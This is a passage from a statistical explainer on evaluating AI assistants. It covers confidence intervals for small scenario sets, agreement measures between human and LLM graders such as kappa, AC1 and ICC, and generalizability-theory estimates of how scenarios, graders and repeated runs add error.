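Repeated runs also show how a system fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts an agent that always fails the same tasks with one that fails different tasks each time. Both can have the same pass rate, but developers can fix or block the first agent's weak spots, whereas they cannot know in advance where the second will fail. The Princeton researchers run every task five times for this reason.

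Scenarios written from one template have the same problem as repeated runs. Suppose the 20 refund requests come from four templates, each with five variants that change only the customer's name, the product and the amount. If ρ within a template is 0.5, the 20 scenarios count as 20/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 7 independent ones, and the interval for an 80% pass rate widens to roughly 42% to 96%. Similarities can also come from a shared prompt or setting. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests how models play strategic games. Its intervals that accounted for shared prompts, games and histories were typically about four times wider than Wilson intervals that ignored them.

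The simplest remedy is to write more templates. Statistical corrections work less well with so few. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the standard correction for grouped questions also gave unreliable intervals on small sets, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping kept its coverage. Luettgau and colleagues recommend models of this kind, which estimate each group partly from data on related groups, for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. With four templates, however, there is little information about how much templates differ, so the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

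### These scenarios or the situations they represent

Whether the choice of scenarios counts as a source of error depends on what the score is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that a single score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

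If the refund assistant always behaved the same way, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 80%, because a second run of the same 20 scenarios would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy (how often it handles forbidden refunds correctly across all such requests) could still be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on one benchmark without there being good evidence that they differ on similar questions. The usual interval from a simple average is meant for generalized accuracy and is too wide for benchmark accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' study, intervals that treated all runs as independent were about twice as wide as they should have been for the fixed problem set, but too narrow for new problems.

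*Not the Same Protector* (2026) is an extreme case because it used a single written situation, running models on it 30 times per condition. When a behaviour appeared in all 30 runs, the Wilson interval for its rate was 89% to 100%. The paper states that such intervals describe variation within that condition and don't support conclusions about other situations.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. A simple version for pass-or-fail scenarios is

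log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a + dᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of passing scenario i, a is the system's general ability, and dᵢ is how easy that scenario is compared with the others. The model treats the dᵢ as random draws from a bell curve and estimates how widely they spread. Generalized accuracy is the pass probability averaged over the whole curve, and benchmark accuracy is the average over the scenarios in the set. A single run of one system cannot separate differences in difficulty from luck, so fitting the model requires repeated runs or results from several systems.

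Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed models gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals, but they depend on more assumptions. The mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. In an example from NIST's announcement of the report, a group of models averages about 83% on two tasks, reading tables and judging logical arguments. On the table task, their results vary less between runs of the same question but more between questions than on the logic task, so repeated runs would do less to improve an estimate of generalized accuracy.

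No such model can correct for a biased choice of scenarios. Intervals for generalized accuracy treat the scenarios as a random sample from a wider population, but hand-written test sets are rarely random samples. Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems available instead of drawing them at random, and acknowledge that the wider population is an idealisation. Building early tests from real failures, as Anthropic suggests, is a good way to find faults, but the pass rate then measures performance on requests like those that went wrong before, which are probably harder than typical requests.

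### When a few scenarios are enough

A few scenarios are enough to detect a large effect. If an assistant fails nine of ten independent scenarios before a change and only one after it, with eight gains and no losses, the exact test gives p = 0.008. Twenty scenarios can therefore be plenty early in development but too few later, when each improvement is only a few points.

A single failure can also matter, whatever the pass rate. If an agent deletes a customer's records in one scenario, and someone confirms it from the transcript, the company knows that this can happen. Princeton University recommends reporting the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count equally as failures in an average.

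A few scenarios without a failure are only weak evidence that failures are rare. After 20 such scenarios, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). To show that critical errors occur in fewer than 5% of cases, the limit that the referral-programme team set, an evaluator would need 59 independent scenarios without one.

A small set is also enough when it covers every case of interest. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose full list of questions is public. Similarly, a company might only want to know how its assistant handles 20 standard requests in a fixed form. Differences in difficulty between the requests then add no uncertainty to the score. Its variance is W/(N × R), which the company can make as small as it likes by running each request more times. But if customers can phrase those requests in their own words, the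 20 wordings in the test are again only a sample.

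## How agreement between raters is measured

The intervals above are calculated as if every verdict were correct, but another rater might have decided differently. Suppose two people read the refund assistant's 20 replies and give the same verdict on 16 of them, or 80%. They may agree because both can tell a good reply from a bad one, or because almost all the replies were good and both people passed nearly everything. Several statistics are meant to distinguish these cases, and they can give very different values for the same ratings.

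### Agreement with oneself, with other raters and with people

Self-consistency is how closely one rater's repeated ratings of the same behaviour match. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different raters' ratings of that behaviour match. Agreement between a grader and qualified people is evidence about the grader's accuracy. High self-consistency does not show that a grader is accurate. Im's customer-service grader, for example, was consistent but often wrong. Agreement between two graders is only weak evidence of accuracy, because both may pass any reply that sounds polite.

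Low self-consistency is still a problem, because a grader whose ratings keep changing can't match a fixed reference every time. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore check it first in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They make trivial changes to the grader's prompt (a typo, extra line breaks or a few synonyms) and compare the grader with people only if its ratings stay stable. Stability can depend on the criterion. When GPT-4o-mini rated summaries, the paper's index of instability (0 is best) was 0.04 for relevance and 0.92 for factual consistency.

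A model's ratings can change from run to run even when the prompt does not. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each on the same material. One test was MT-Bench, where the rater picks the better of two chatbot conversations or declares a tie. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the comparisons.

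Taking the majority verdict of the three runs raised Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6% on a test of whether summaries contradict their source, and the other two models gained more than two points. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity, the share of true passes that a grader passes, and specificity, the share of true failures that it fails. Haldar and Hockenmaier also switched off random sampling, which makes a model give the same answer every time, and accuracy was then 0.2 to 0.7 points below that of an average single run. These drops are no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, though Haldar and Hockenmaier see a trade-off between consistency and accuracy.

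A grader's agreement with people also depends on who those people are. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement on a set of rated news summaries, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement among experts was 0.80 on factual consistency but only 0.40 on relevance. Agreement between experts and crowd workers did not exceed 0.25 on any criterion, so no grader could have matched both groups well.

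### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of scenarios that two raters rate the same. It is easy to understand, but two raters who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. If each passes 85% of replies at random, they will agree on an average of 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them.

Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that the raters could have achieved beyond it:

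κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If one rater passes a share p of the scenarios and the other a share q, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

Here are two sets of 20 scenarios in which the raters agree equally often:

| | Mostly good replies | Half good, half bad |
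|---|---|---|
| Both raters pass | 15 | 8 |
| Both raters fail | 1 | 8 |
| Only the first rater passes | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second rater passes | 2 | 2 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 74.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.60 |

### Is a low kappa a flaw or a warning?

Statisticians call the left-hand result the kappa paradox, and it is common in practice. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about AI harms, kappa was 0 wherever one of two annotators gave every item the same label. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but kappa was again 0.

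Critics of kappa blame its estimate of chance. The formula treats the raters as if they handed out all their verdicts at random, at their usual rates, but two people who both pass a plainly good reply are probably not guessing. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 with a different chance term. For two categories it is

chance agreement = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, this can never exceed 0.5. For the mostly good replies it is 0.255, and AC1 comes out at 0.73. For the evenly split set AC1 equals kappa, at 0.60.

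Another good argument from the critics is that kappa depends on the test set's mix of good and bad replies as well as on the rater's accuracy. A grader that passes 90% of good replies and fails 90% of bad ones is 90% accurate on any mix, but its kappa against a perfect reference is 0.80 if half the replies are good and 0.43 if 95% are.

Still, the low kappa for the left-hand table reflects real disagreement about which replies fail. Each rater failed three replies, but only one reply was failed by both. If the first rater is a human expert and the second a grader, the grader caught one of the three replies the expert failed. In the right-hand table it caught eight in ten. This difference should matter to a company that wants to find forbidden refunds, yet AC1 is higher for the left-hand table. In the extreme case, a grader passes all 20 replies when the expert fails three. Its percent agreement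 is 85% and its AC1 is 0.83, but its kappa is 0, which is appropriate for a grader that never fails anything.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites work for and against replacing kappa with AC1. In one set of simulations, AC1 varied less between samples than several versions of kappa, which is an advantage when samples are small and uneven. Vach and Gerke object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model of chance, so AC1 is not a corrected version of kappa. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, add that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", don't apply to AC1.

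The figure of 0.22 is best read as a sign of too little evidence, because twenty scenarios with about three failures cannot show whether the raters recognise failures reliably. The remedy is to rate more bad replies. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives an example from RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The standard loading code always puts the better response first, so the correct answer is the same for every pair and kappa is 0 for every grader, however good. With the order randomised, the same benchmark gave kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

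### Ordered ratings, continuous scores and larger panels

Cohen's kappa works for two raters and unordered categories. On a scale from 1 to 5, it counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, just like ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. With linear weights, a one-point difference counts a quarter as much as the maximum difference of four points, and with quadratic weights a sixteenth as much.

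Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each scenario, it calculates the share of rater pairs that agree, so two passes and a fail give one agreeing pair out of three. It then averages these shares and corrects the average for chance agreement, which it estimates from how often the whole panel uses each category. Every scenario must have the same number of ratings.

Krippendorff's alpha has no such restriction and is calculated from disagreements:

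α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. It is usually 0 or 1 for categories and can be the squared difference for numerical scores. Alpha has the same problem with uneven categories as kappa. It is 0.24 and 0.61 for the two tables above, slightly higher than kappa because it corrects for small samples. Gwet's AC2 is the weighted version of AC1, for ordered ratings and scores.

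For continuous scores, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the scenarios:

ICC = scenario variance / (scenario variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance reflects some raters being stricter than others, and residual variance is everything else. The version of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) that includes rater variance measures absolute agreement, while the consistency version leaves it out and so ignores strictness. Either version can be calculated for a single rater or for a panel's average, which is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel. Geijer and colleagues warn that an ICC cannot be interpreted unless the researcher states which version it is. They also pass on a suggestion to use at least 30 observations and three raters.

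The table below follows advice from Geijer and colleagues and from *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research.

| Ratings | Two raters | Three or more raters | Some ratings missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, such as pass or fail | Cohen's kappa, AC1 | Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha, AC1 | Krippendorff's alpha, AC1 |
| Ordered ratings, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, AC2 | Krippendorff's alpha, AC2 | Krippendorff's alpha, AC2 |
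| Continuous scores | ICC | ICC, Krippendorff's alpha | ICC, Krippendorff's alpha |

A team could more than double its reported agreement by choosing a different statistic for the same ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared graders with human ratings of a legal search system on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-4o's percent agreement was 56%. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.35, its alpha was 0.70, and its AC2 was 0.63 with linear weights and 0.78 with quadratic weights. Pradhan and colleagues prefer AC2 because their ratings were skewed.

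### A stricter rater can still correlate perfectly

Many papers report the correlation between a grader's scores and people's scores instead. Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, so it ignores a constant difference between them. Suppose two raters score five replies out of 5, and a reply needs a 4 to pass:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Pass rate |
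|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Second rater | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 20% |

The correlation and the ICC for consistency are both 1, yet the raters never give the same score and their pass rates are 60 percentage points apart. The ICC for absolute agreement is 0.5, because half of the variation in the scores comes from the second rater's strictness.

In Pradhan and colleagues' comparison, LLaMA2-70B gave the same rating as people only 26% of the time, but its rank correlation with their ratings was 0.68. A grader like this may still be good enough to compare two systems, but not to measure how good either one is.

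When raters give pass-or-fail verdicts, a difference in strictness may also not show up in kappa. Suppose both raters pass 10 replies, both fail 6, and the first rater alone passes the other 4. Agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.60, the same as in the evenly split table. The difference shows only in the counts, where every disagreement goes the same way and the pass rates are 70% and 50%.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, point out that reporting extra correlation coefficients adds no information here. With two categories, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall (corrected for ties) correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal, so a paper that reports three of them has only one piece of evidence. Kappa does add information, because it is lower than their shared value when the two raters' pass rates differ.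 In the example just given, the correlation is 0.65 and kappa is 0.60, but this gap doesn't show which rater is stricter.

### The rating scale and the spread of quality

Measured agreement between raters can vary with the grading scale, even though a score out of 100 can be converted to one out of 5 by dividing by 20. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with 12 graduate students and six language models. The students and models all rated the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and could use fractions on all three. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

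Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale gives the best match. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because with 150 items each of these figures is uncertain by about ±0.05. The ranking also changes between benchmarks. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, and the 0–100 scale did best for judging how similar two sentences are.

The evidence is firmer on how well each model agrees with itself across scales. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. For detecting toxic text, the average ICC was 0.95, so the scale hardly mattered. For the open-ended answers in MT-Bench, the average was 0.74, and for the smallest model, Mistral-7B, it was 0.48. If a team changes the scale halfway through a project on a subjective task, some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the change of scale.

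The study also shows that the ICC depends on how much the items differ, as kappa depends on the mix of passes and failures. On the 0–5 scale, average model and human scores for MT-Bench answers differed by 8.5% of the scale, and the ICC was 0.52. For sentence similarity, they differed by 10.2%, but the ICC was 0.91, probably because the sentence pairs ranged from unrelated to nearly identical, so the gap was small compared with the real differences between pairs.

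Pooling different tasks raises the ICC for the same reason. The panel of six models had an ICC of 0.94 over all 150 items but 0.57 on the summaries alone. A grader checked on a broad mixture of tasks may therefore be much less reliable on 20 similar refund requests.

### How uncertain kappa is with 20 scenarios

Kappa is an estimate from a sample, like a pass rate, and it is usually less precise. A standard large-sample formula, published by Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt in 1969, gives these 95% intervals for the two tables:

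| | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly good replies | 0.22 | −0.33 to 0.76 |
| Half good, half bad | 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.95 |

The first interval runs from worse than chance to good agreement. It is wider because kappa divides by 1 minus chance agreement. That division doubles any sampling error in the observed agreement when chance agreement is 50%, and roughly quadruples it when chance agreement is 74.5%.

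Kappa is unstable with so few scenarios. In the first table, if both raters had passed the one reply they both failed, they would still agree on 80% of replies, but kappa would drop from 0.22 to −0.11. The bootstrap resamples the scenarios, and about 36% of the resamples leave that reply out, which makes kappa zero or negative.

A team would need about 250 scenarios to estimate kappa to within 0.1 if half the replies were bad, and about 590 if the mix were as uneven as in the first table. Rating more bad replies usually takes less work than rating hundreds of extra good ones.

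### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues applied several of these measures at a much larger scale. They tested 21 graders from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the graders matched the human verdict in 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. For every grader, kappa was 33 to 42 points below percent agreement.

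The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. On MT-Bench, a rater can prefer the first response, prefer the second or call a tie. If chance agreement is about one third, as the paper assumes, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.78. Chance agreement would have to be 71% to produce the reported values of about 0.48. More likely, the percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the best grader's agreement was 95.6% and its kappa was 0.90, close to what chance correction alone would give. The low MT-Bench values therefore partly result from how the graders handle ties.

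Human raters also disagree on these comparisons. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's analysis of a smaller part of MT-Bench, they agreed with one another 82.7% of the time, with an alpha of 0.48. The two studies calculated agreement somewhat differently, but the best graders seem to match people about as well as people match each other. A grader's kappa on one kind of task is a poor guide to its kappa on another. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench, which tests factual and logical correctness, while Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 0.47 to 0.28.

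Norman and colleagues found that a model can be highly self-consistent and still biased towards one position. They repeated the same comparisons and also swapped the order of the two responses. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-consistency, with an alpha of 0.99 between runs, but it favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons. Swapping the responses changed its verdict 19% of the time on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had an alpha of 0.99, but its position bias was milder, with one position favoured about 62% of the time.

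Consistency was high partly because all the graders ran with random sampling set to the minimum. Norman and colleagues suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and graders that reason before answering may behave differently.

### What to report alongside the coefficient

Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on language-model graders and found that most left out details needed to interpret the agreement figures. Their 11-item checklist begins with the type of rating, which determines which coefficients make sense. For pass-or-fail ratings, they recommend percent agreement, kappa, at most one correlation, and the counts of each kind of agreement and disagreement. If one rater gave every reply the same rating, they recommend publishing the counts and marking the undefined coefficients as not applicable, instead of dropping the criterion or entering a zero.

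Measured agreement can depend on how replies that a grader declines to rate are counted. Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 judgments in which the grader and the person could each answer "met", "not met" or "cannot assess". Leaving out every case where either answered "cannot assess" gives 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Counting those answers as "not met" gives 70% and 0.39, and treating them as a third category gives 60% and 0.37. These figures measure different things, so a report should name the method and state how often the grader abstained.

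The team also needs to state the level at which it measures agreement. The refund rubric has four criteria, so 20 scenarios produce 80 decisions. Suppose every reply keeps to policy, has its facts right and offers a next step, but two raters disagree about politeness every time. They agree on 75% of the decisions but on all 20 pass verdicts, because those replies pass with or without the politeness points. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest reporting agreement over all decisions, averaged by criterion, and on the final verdicts. They advise resampling whole scenarios to calculate intervals, because one misreading of a reply can affect several of its criteria.

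## How scenarios, graders and repeated runs each add error

An agreement coefficient measures how closely raters match, but not how much their disagreements distort a comparison between two systems. Two graders can disagree about many replies and still give both systems the right averages if their disagreements cancel out. They can also agree on nearly everything and differ only about one system's replies, which shifts that system's average every time. Generalizability theory, which educational researchers developed from the 1960s onwards, separates these cases by splitting the variation in scores into parts that come from the systems, the scenarios, the graders and repeated runs.

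### The parts of a score's variation

When several systems reply to the same scenarios and several graders rate every reply, the ratings vary partly because of real differences between the systems, which the evaluator wants to measure. They also vary because some scenarios are harder than others and some graders are stricter. Interactions add more variation, as when a system is unusually good at certain scenarios or a grader is unusually generous to a certain system. The remaining variation comes from combinations of all three factors, such as a grader who likes one system's replies to one kind of request, and from random changes between runs.

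A hard scenario or a strict grader lowers every system's score about equally, so neither distorts a comparison between systems that share scenarios and graders. The error that does distort it is relative error. With n scenarios and k graders it is

relative error = V(system × scenario)/n + V(system × grader)/k + V(remainder)/(n × k)

where V stands for variance. Two further formulas build on it:

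reliability = V(system) / (V(system) + relative error)

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × relative error)

Reliability is the share of the variation in the systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them. The smallest detectable difference is the smallest observed gap between two systems that reaches the 0.05 threshold. The 2 accounts for error in both scores. If the true gap is this size, a test will miss it about half the time. A test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap about 1.4 times as large.

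Suppose graders score replies from 0 to 5, and the variances are 0.04 for systems, 0.30 for system by scenario, 0.02 for system by grader and 0.50 for the remainder. These values are invented but realistic. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated 0.044 for systems and 0.286 for system by scenario on questions from MT-Bench. With one grader and 20 scenarios, the relative error is 0.30/20 + 0.02 + 0.50/20 = 0.06, and the reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.06) = 0.40.

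| Scenarios | Reliability, one grader | Reliability, three graders | Smallest detectable difference, one grader | Smallest detectable difference, three graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.23 |

### One grader's preference for one system

With a single grader, ten times as many scenarios raise the reliability from 0.40 to 0.63, and no number of scenarios raises it above 0.67. The system-by-grader term has no n in it, so it stays at 0.02 when every other error has shrunk to nothing. The ceiling for one grader is therefore

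V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × grader)) = 0.04/0.06 = 0.67

To see why, imagine that two graders have each rated two assistants on so many scenarios that chance no longer matters:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Assistant B | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Grader 1 scores half a point higher than Grader 2 overall, and the two also rank the assistants differently. Grader 1 puts assistant A ahead by 0.4, while Grader 2 puts assistant B ahead by 0.2. A team that used only Grader 1 would expect to find A ahead by 0.4 whether it ran 20 scenarios or 20,000, and adding scenarios would narrow the interval around that lead.

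In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models graded the MT-Bench conversations of three models on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, the five graders gave GPT-5.2 a score of 8.72 and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B a score of 7.13, a gap of about 1.6 points. That gap disappeared when Qwen was the only grader. Qwen scored its own conversations at 8.02 and those of GPT-5.2 at 7.91, a difference within the margin of error.

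In Anand's data, self-preference explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of the system-by-grader variance. Most of the variance came from other differences in graders' preferences, so a team can't avoid it just by never letting a model grade itself.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how the choice of grader and instruction wording affects confidence intervals. It used 4,676 pairs of chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes for the better of two replies. Three graders each judged every pair with five wordings of the instructions, and the average over all 15 combinations served as the true value. The usual 95% interval from one grader and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs. With 2,000 pairs, it contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed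 the interval around that one grader's answer.

### What the Spearman–Brown formula predicts

An older formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, predicts the reliability of a test that becomes k times as long. If the present reliability is ρ, it is

new reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In Stanford AIMS Lab's example, a 50-question benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 should reach 0.89 with 100 questions and 0.94 with 200. The formula also works for extra graders, provided that all the error shrinks as k grows. With unlimited scenarios, the only error left comes from the graders' preferences, so using three graders instead of one raises reliability from 0.67 to 0.86, as in the table.

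With 20 scenarios, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.67 for three graders, but the true figure is 0.57. All three rate the same 20 replies, so adding graders doesn't average out the error from the choice of scenarios. The prediction would be right if each grader rated replies to 20 new scenarios. The formula overestimates the benefit of extra scenarios even more. For an increase from 20 to 200, it predicts 0.87 instead of 0.63, because it wrongly assumes that more scenarios average out the grader's preference. A team that knows only its overall reliability therefore can't tell how much adding scenarios or graders would improve it.

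### Ceilings on four sets of prompts

Anand estimated the variances from about 350,000 judgments. The 42 systems were 14 models, each tested with three sets of instructions. Nine graders scored the systems' replies from 0 to 5 with one general-purpose rubric. The prompts came from three public benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a fourth set that Anand built by keeping only prompts on which systems' scores differed widely in a trial.

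Three of the nine graders were not ones a team would normally pick. One was deliberately weak, one was outdated, and one was a copy of another grader, accessed through a different provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models, as the main panel and reports results for all nine for comparison.

| Prompts | Single-grader ceiling, nine admitted | Single-grader ceiling, six admitted | Graders needed for 0.80, nine admitted | Graders needed for 0.80, six admitted |
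|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Selected prompts | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

A reliability of 0.80 is a conventional minimum. The two right-hand columns assume 30 prompts. The ceilings depend heavily on which graders are included, so a reliability is hard to interpret if the paper doesn't name its graders. On two of the four sets, one current grader is enough to reach 0.80.

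The number of graders needed for MT-Bench is as high as 25 mostly because there are only 30 prompts. A reliability of 0.80 allows a relative error of 0.044/4 = 0.011, and 30 prompts contribute 0.286/30 = 0.0095 of that, however many graders there are. With 60 prompts and the same variances, about six graders would be enough.

Reliability also depends on which systems are compared. Among ten current frontier models, real differences between systems made up only 2.8% of the variation in MT-Bench scores, compared with 4.5% for the full collection. If the aim is to distinguish models, rather than combinations of model and instructions, the highest reliability nine graders can reach on MT-Bench falls from 0.600 to 0.404.

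Anand then compared the smallest detectable differences with published improvements. Seventeen papers reported gains on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale. All 17 gains were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest detectable difference with one grader and the benchmark's full 80 questions. This comparison is probably too strict for some of the papers, because the formula treats the two systems as random picks from the 42, while many papers compare a model with a modified version of itself. A grader that scores one version's style highly will probably do the same for the other, so more of its preference cancels out of the difference between their scores.

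Individual human raters also favour particular systems. For each type of rater, Anand compared the system-by-rater variance with the system variance in an older set of rated news summaries. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for language models, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers, which implies that the reliability of a single rater's scores is at most roughly 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, respectively. The comparison covers only one quality of one kind of text, so it doesn't show that models are more consistent than experts in general.

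### Changing the question that graders answer

MT-Bench has its own grading template, which uses a 1-to-10 scale and provides reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding questions. Anand compared it with the general-purpose rubric on the same 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight graders. The single-grader ceiling was 0.623 with the rubric and 0.798 with the template, which matches the six-grader ceiling in the table only by coincidence. With 30 prompts, a reliability of 0.80 required 18 graders with the rubric and 3 with the template. To reach a reliability of 0.75 with the template, a team could use two graders on 30 prompts or one grader on 77.

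Most of the gain came from the template spreading the systems' scores further apart. The smallest detectable difference, converted to a common 0–5 scale, fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. The template, the scale and the reference answers changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. The result is still encouraging for a team that writes its own reward function, because rewriting a rubric costs much less than tripling the number of graders.

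Asking graders which of two replies is better helped even more. Anand had four graders compare replies from 12 systems with replies from GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts. The ceiling for a single grader was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1. The cleaned data covered only 11 systems, which were easier to tell apart because they ranged from 2023 models to much newer ones. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was still 0.954 to 0.974.

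However, pairwise comparison is susceptible to position bias. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first than when the same reply came second. This advantage varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one, so it cancels out only if every pair is judged in both orders. The median gain in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, smaller than the average advantage from going first.

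A small test can also be imprecise even when the ceiling is high. With both orders, one grader and 30 prompts, the smallest detectable difference was 19.1 percentage points, and with 500 prompts it was still 10.1. Each win or loss provides little information, so pairwise tests need many scenarios. Adding scenarios reduces this error, but it doesn't reduce the error from a grader's preference.

### When the level of the score matters

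A company that checks its assistant against a threshold cannot ignore strict graders or hard scenarios, because there is no second system for them to cancel against. It needs the absolute error:

absolute error = relative error + V(scenario)/n + V(grader)/k + V(scenario × grader)/(n × k)

Messing's study of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, shows that the choice of grader can be a large source of error. Four chat models answered 36 prompts about hazards such as hate speech and self-harm, which gave 141 usable replies. Three graders judged whether each reply was safe, in repeated runs and with several wordings of the instructions. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Disagreements about particular replies added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each grader added 12.4%. The wording by itself contributed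 less than 0.5%.

About 94% of the ratings were "safe". Most of the disagreement came from a small number of borderline replies, and was mainly about whether a refusal was good enough. When any one grader was left out, the grader-related terms still accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance, so their large share was not due to a single unusual grader.

Ordinary standard errors count only the variation between replies, so they miss all of this. In the safety study and a second study on political texts, they were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected standard errors, so the correct intervals would be two to three times as wide. Anand found a similar problem in comparisons between systems, where resampling only the prompts made the margin of error too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

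The 43.8% does not show whether the graders would rank the four chat models differently. Messing's statistical model has no system-by-grader term, so it cannot separate a grader's overall strictness, which leaves the order unchanged, from favouritism towards particular chat models.

### Are graders a random sample or a fixed choice?

All the reliabilities above treat graders as a random sample from a larger group of acceptable ones. A team that chose its grader deliberately, will always use it and has no interest in others can instead treat the grader as fixed. The grader's preferences then become part of what the score measures. In the invented example, the 0.02 moves from the error to the signal. With one grader, reliability rises from 0.40 to 0.60 for 20 scenarios and from 0.63 to 0.94 for 200.

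The reliability of 0.94 comes from the same ratings as the 0.63 but supports a narrower claim, that this grader would rank the systems in much the same way on new scenarios. The 0.63 describes how far another acceptable grader would agree. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated data, shows a similar rise from 0.93 to 0.98 for a panel of three models with four wordings, and asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

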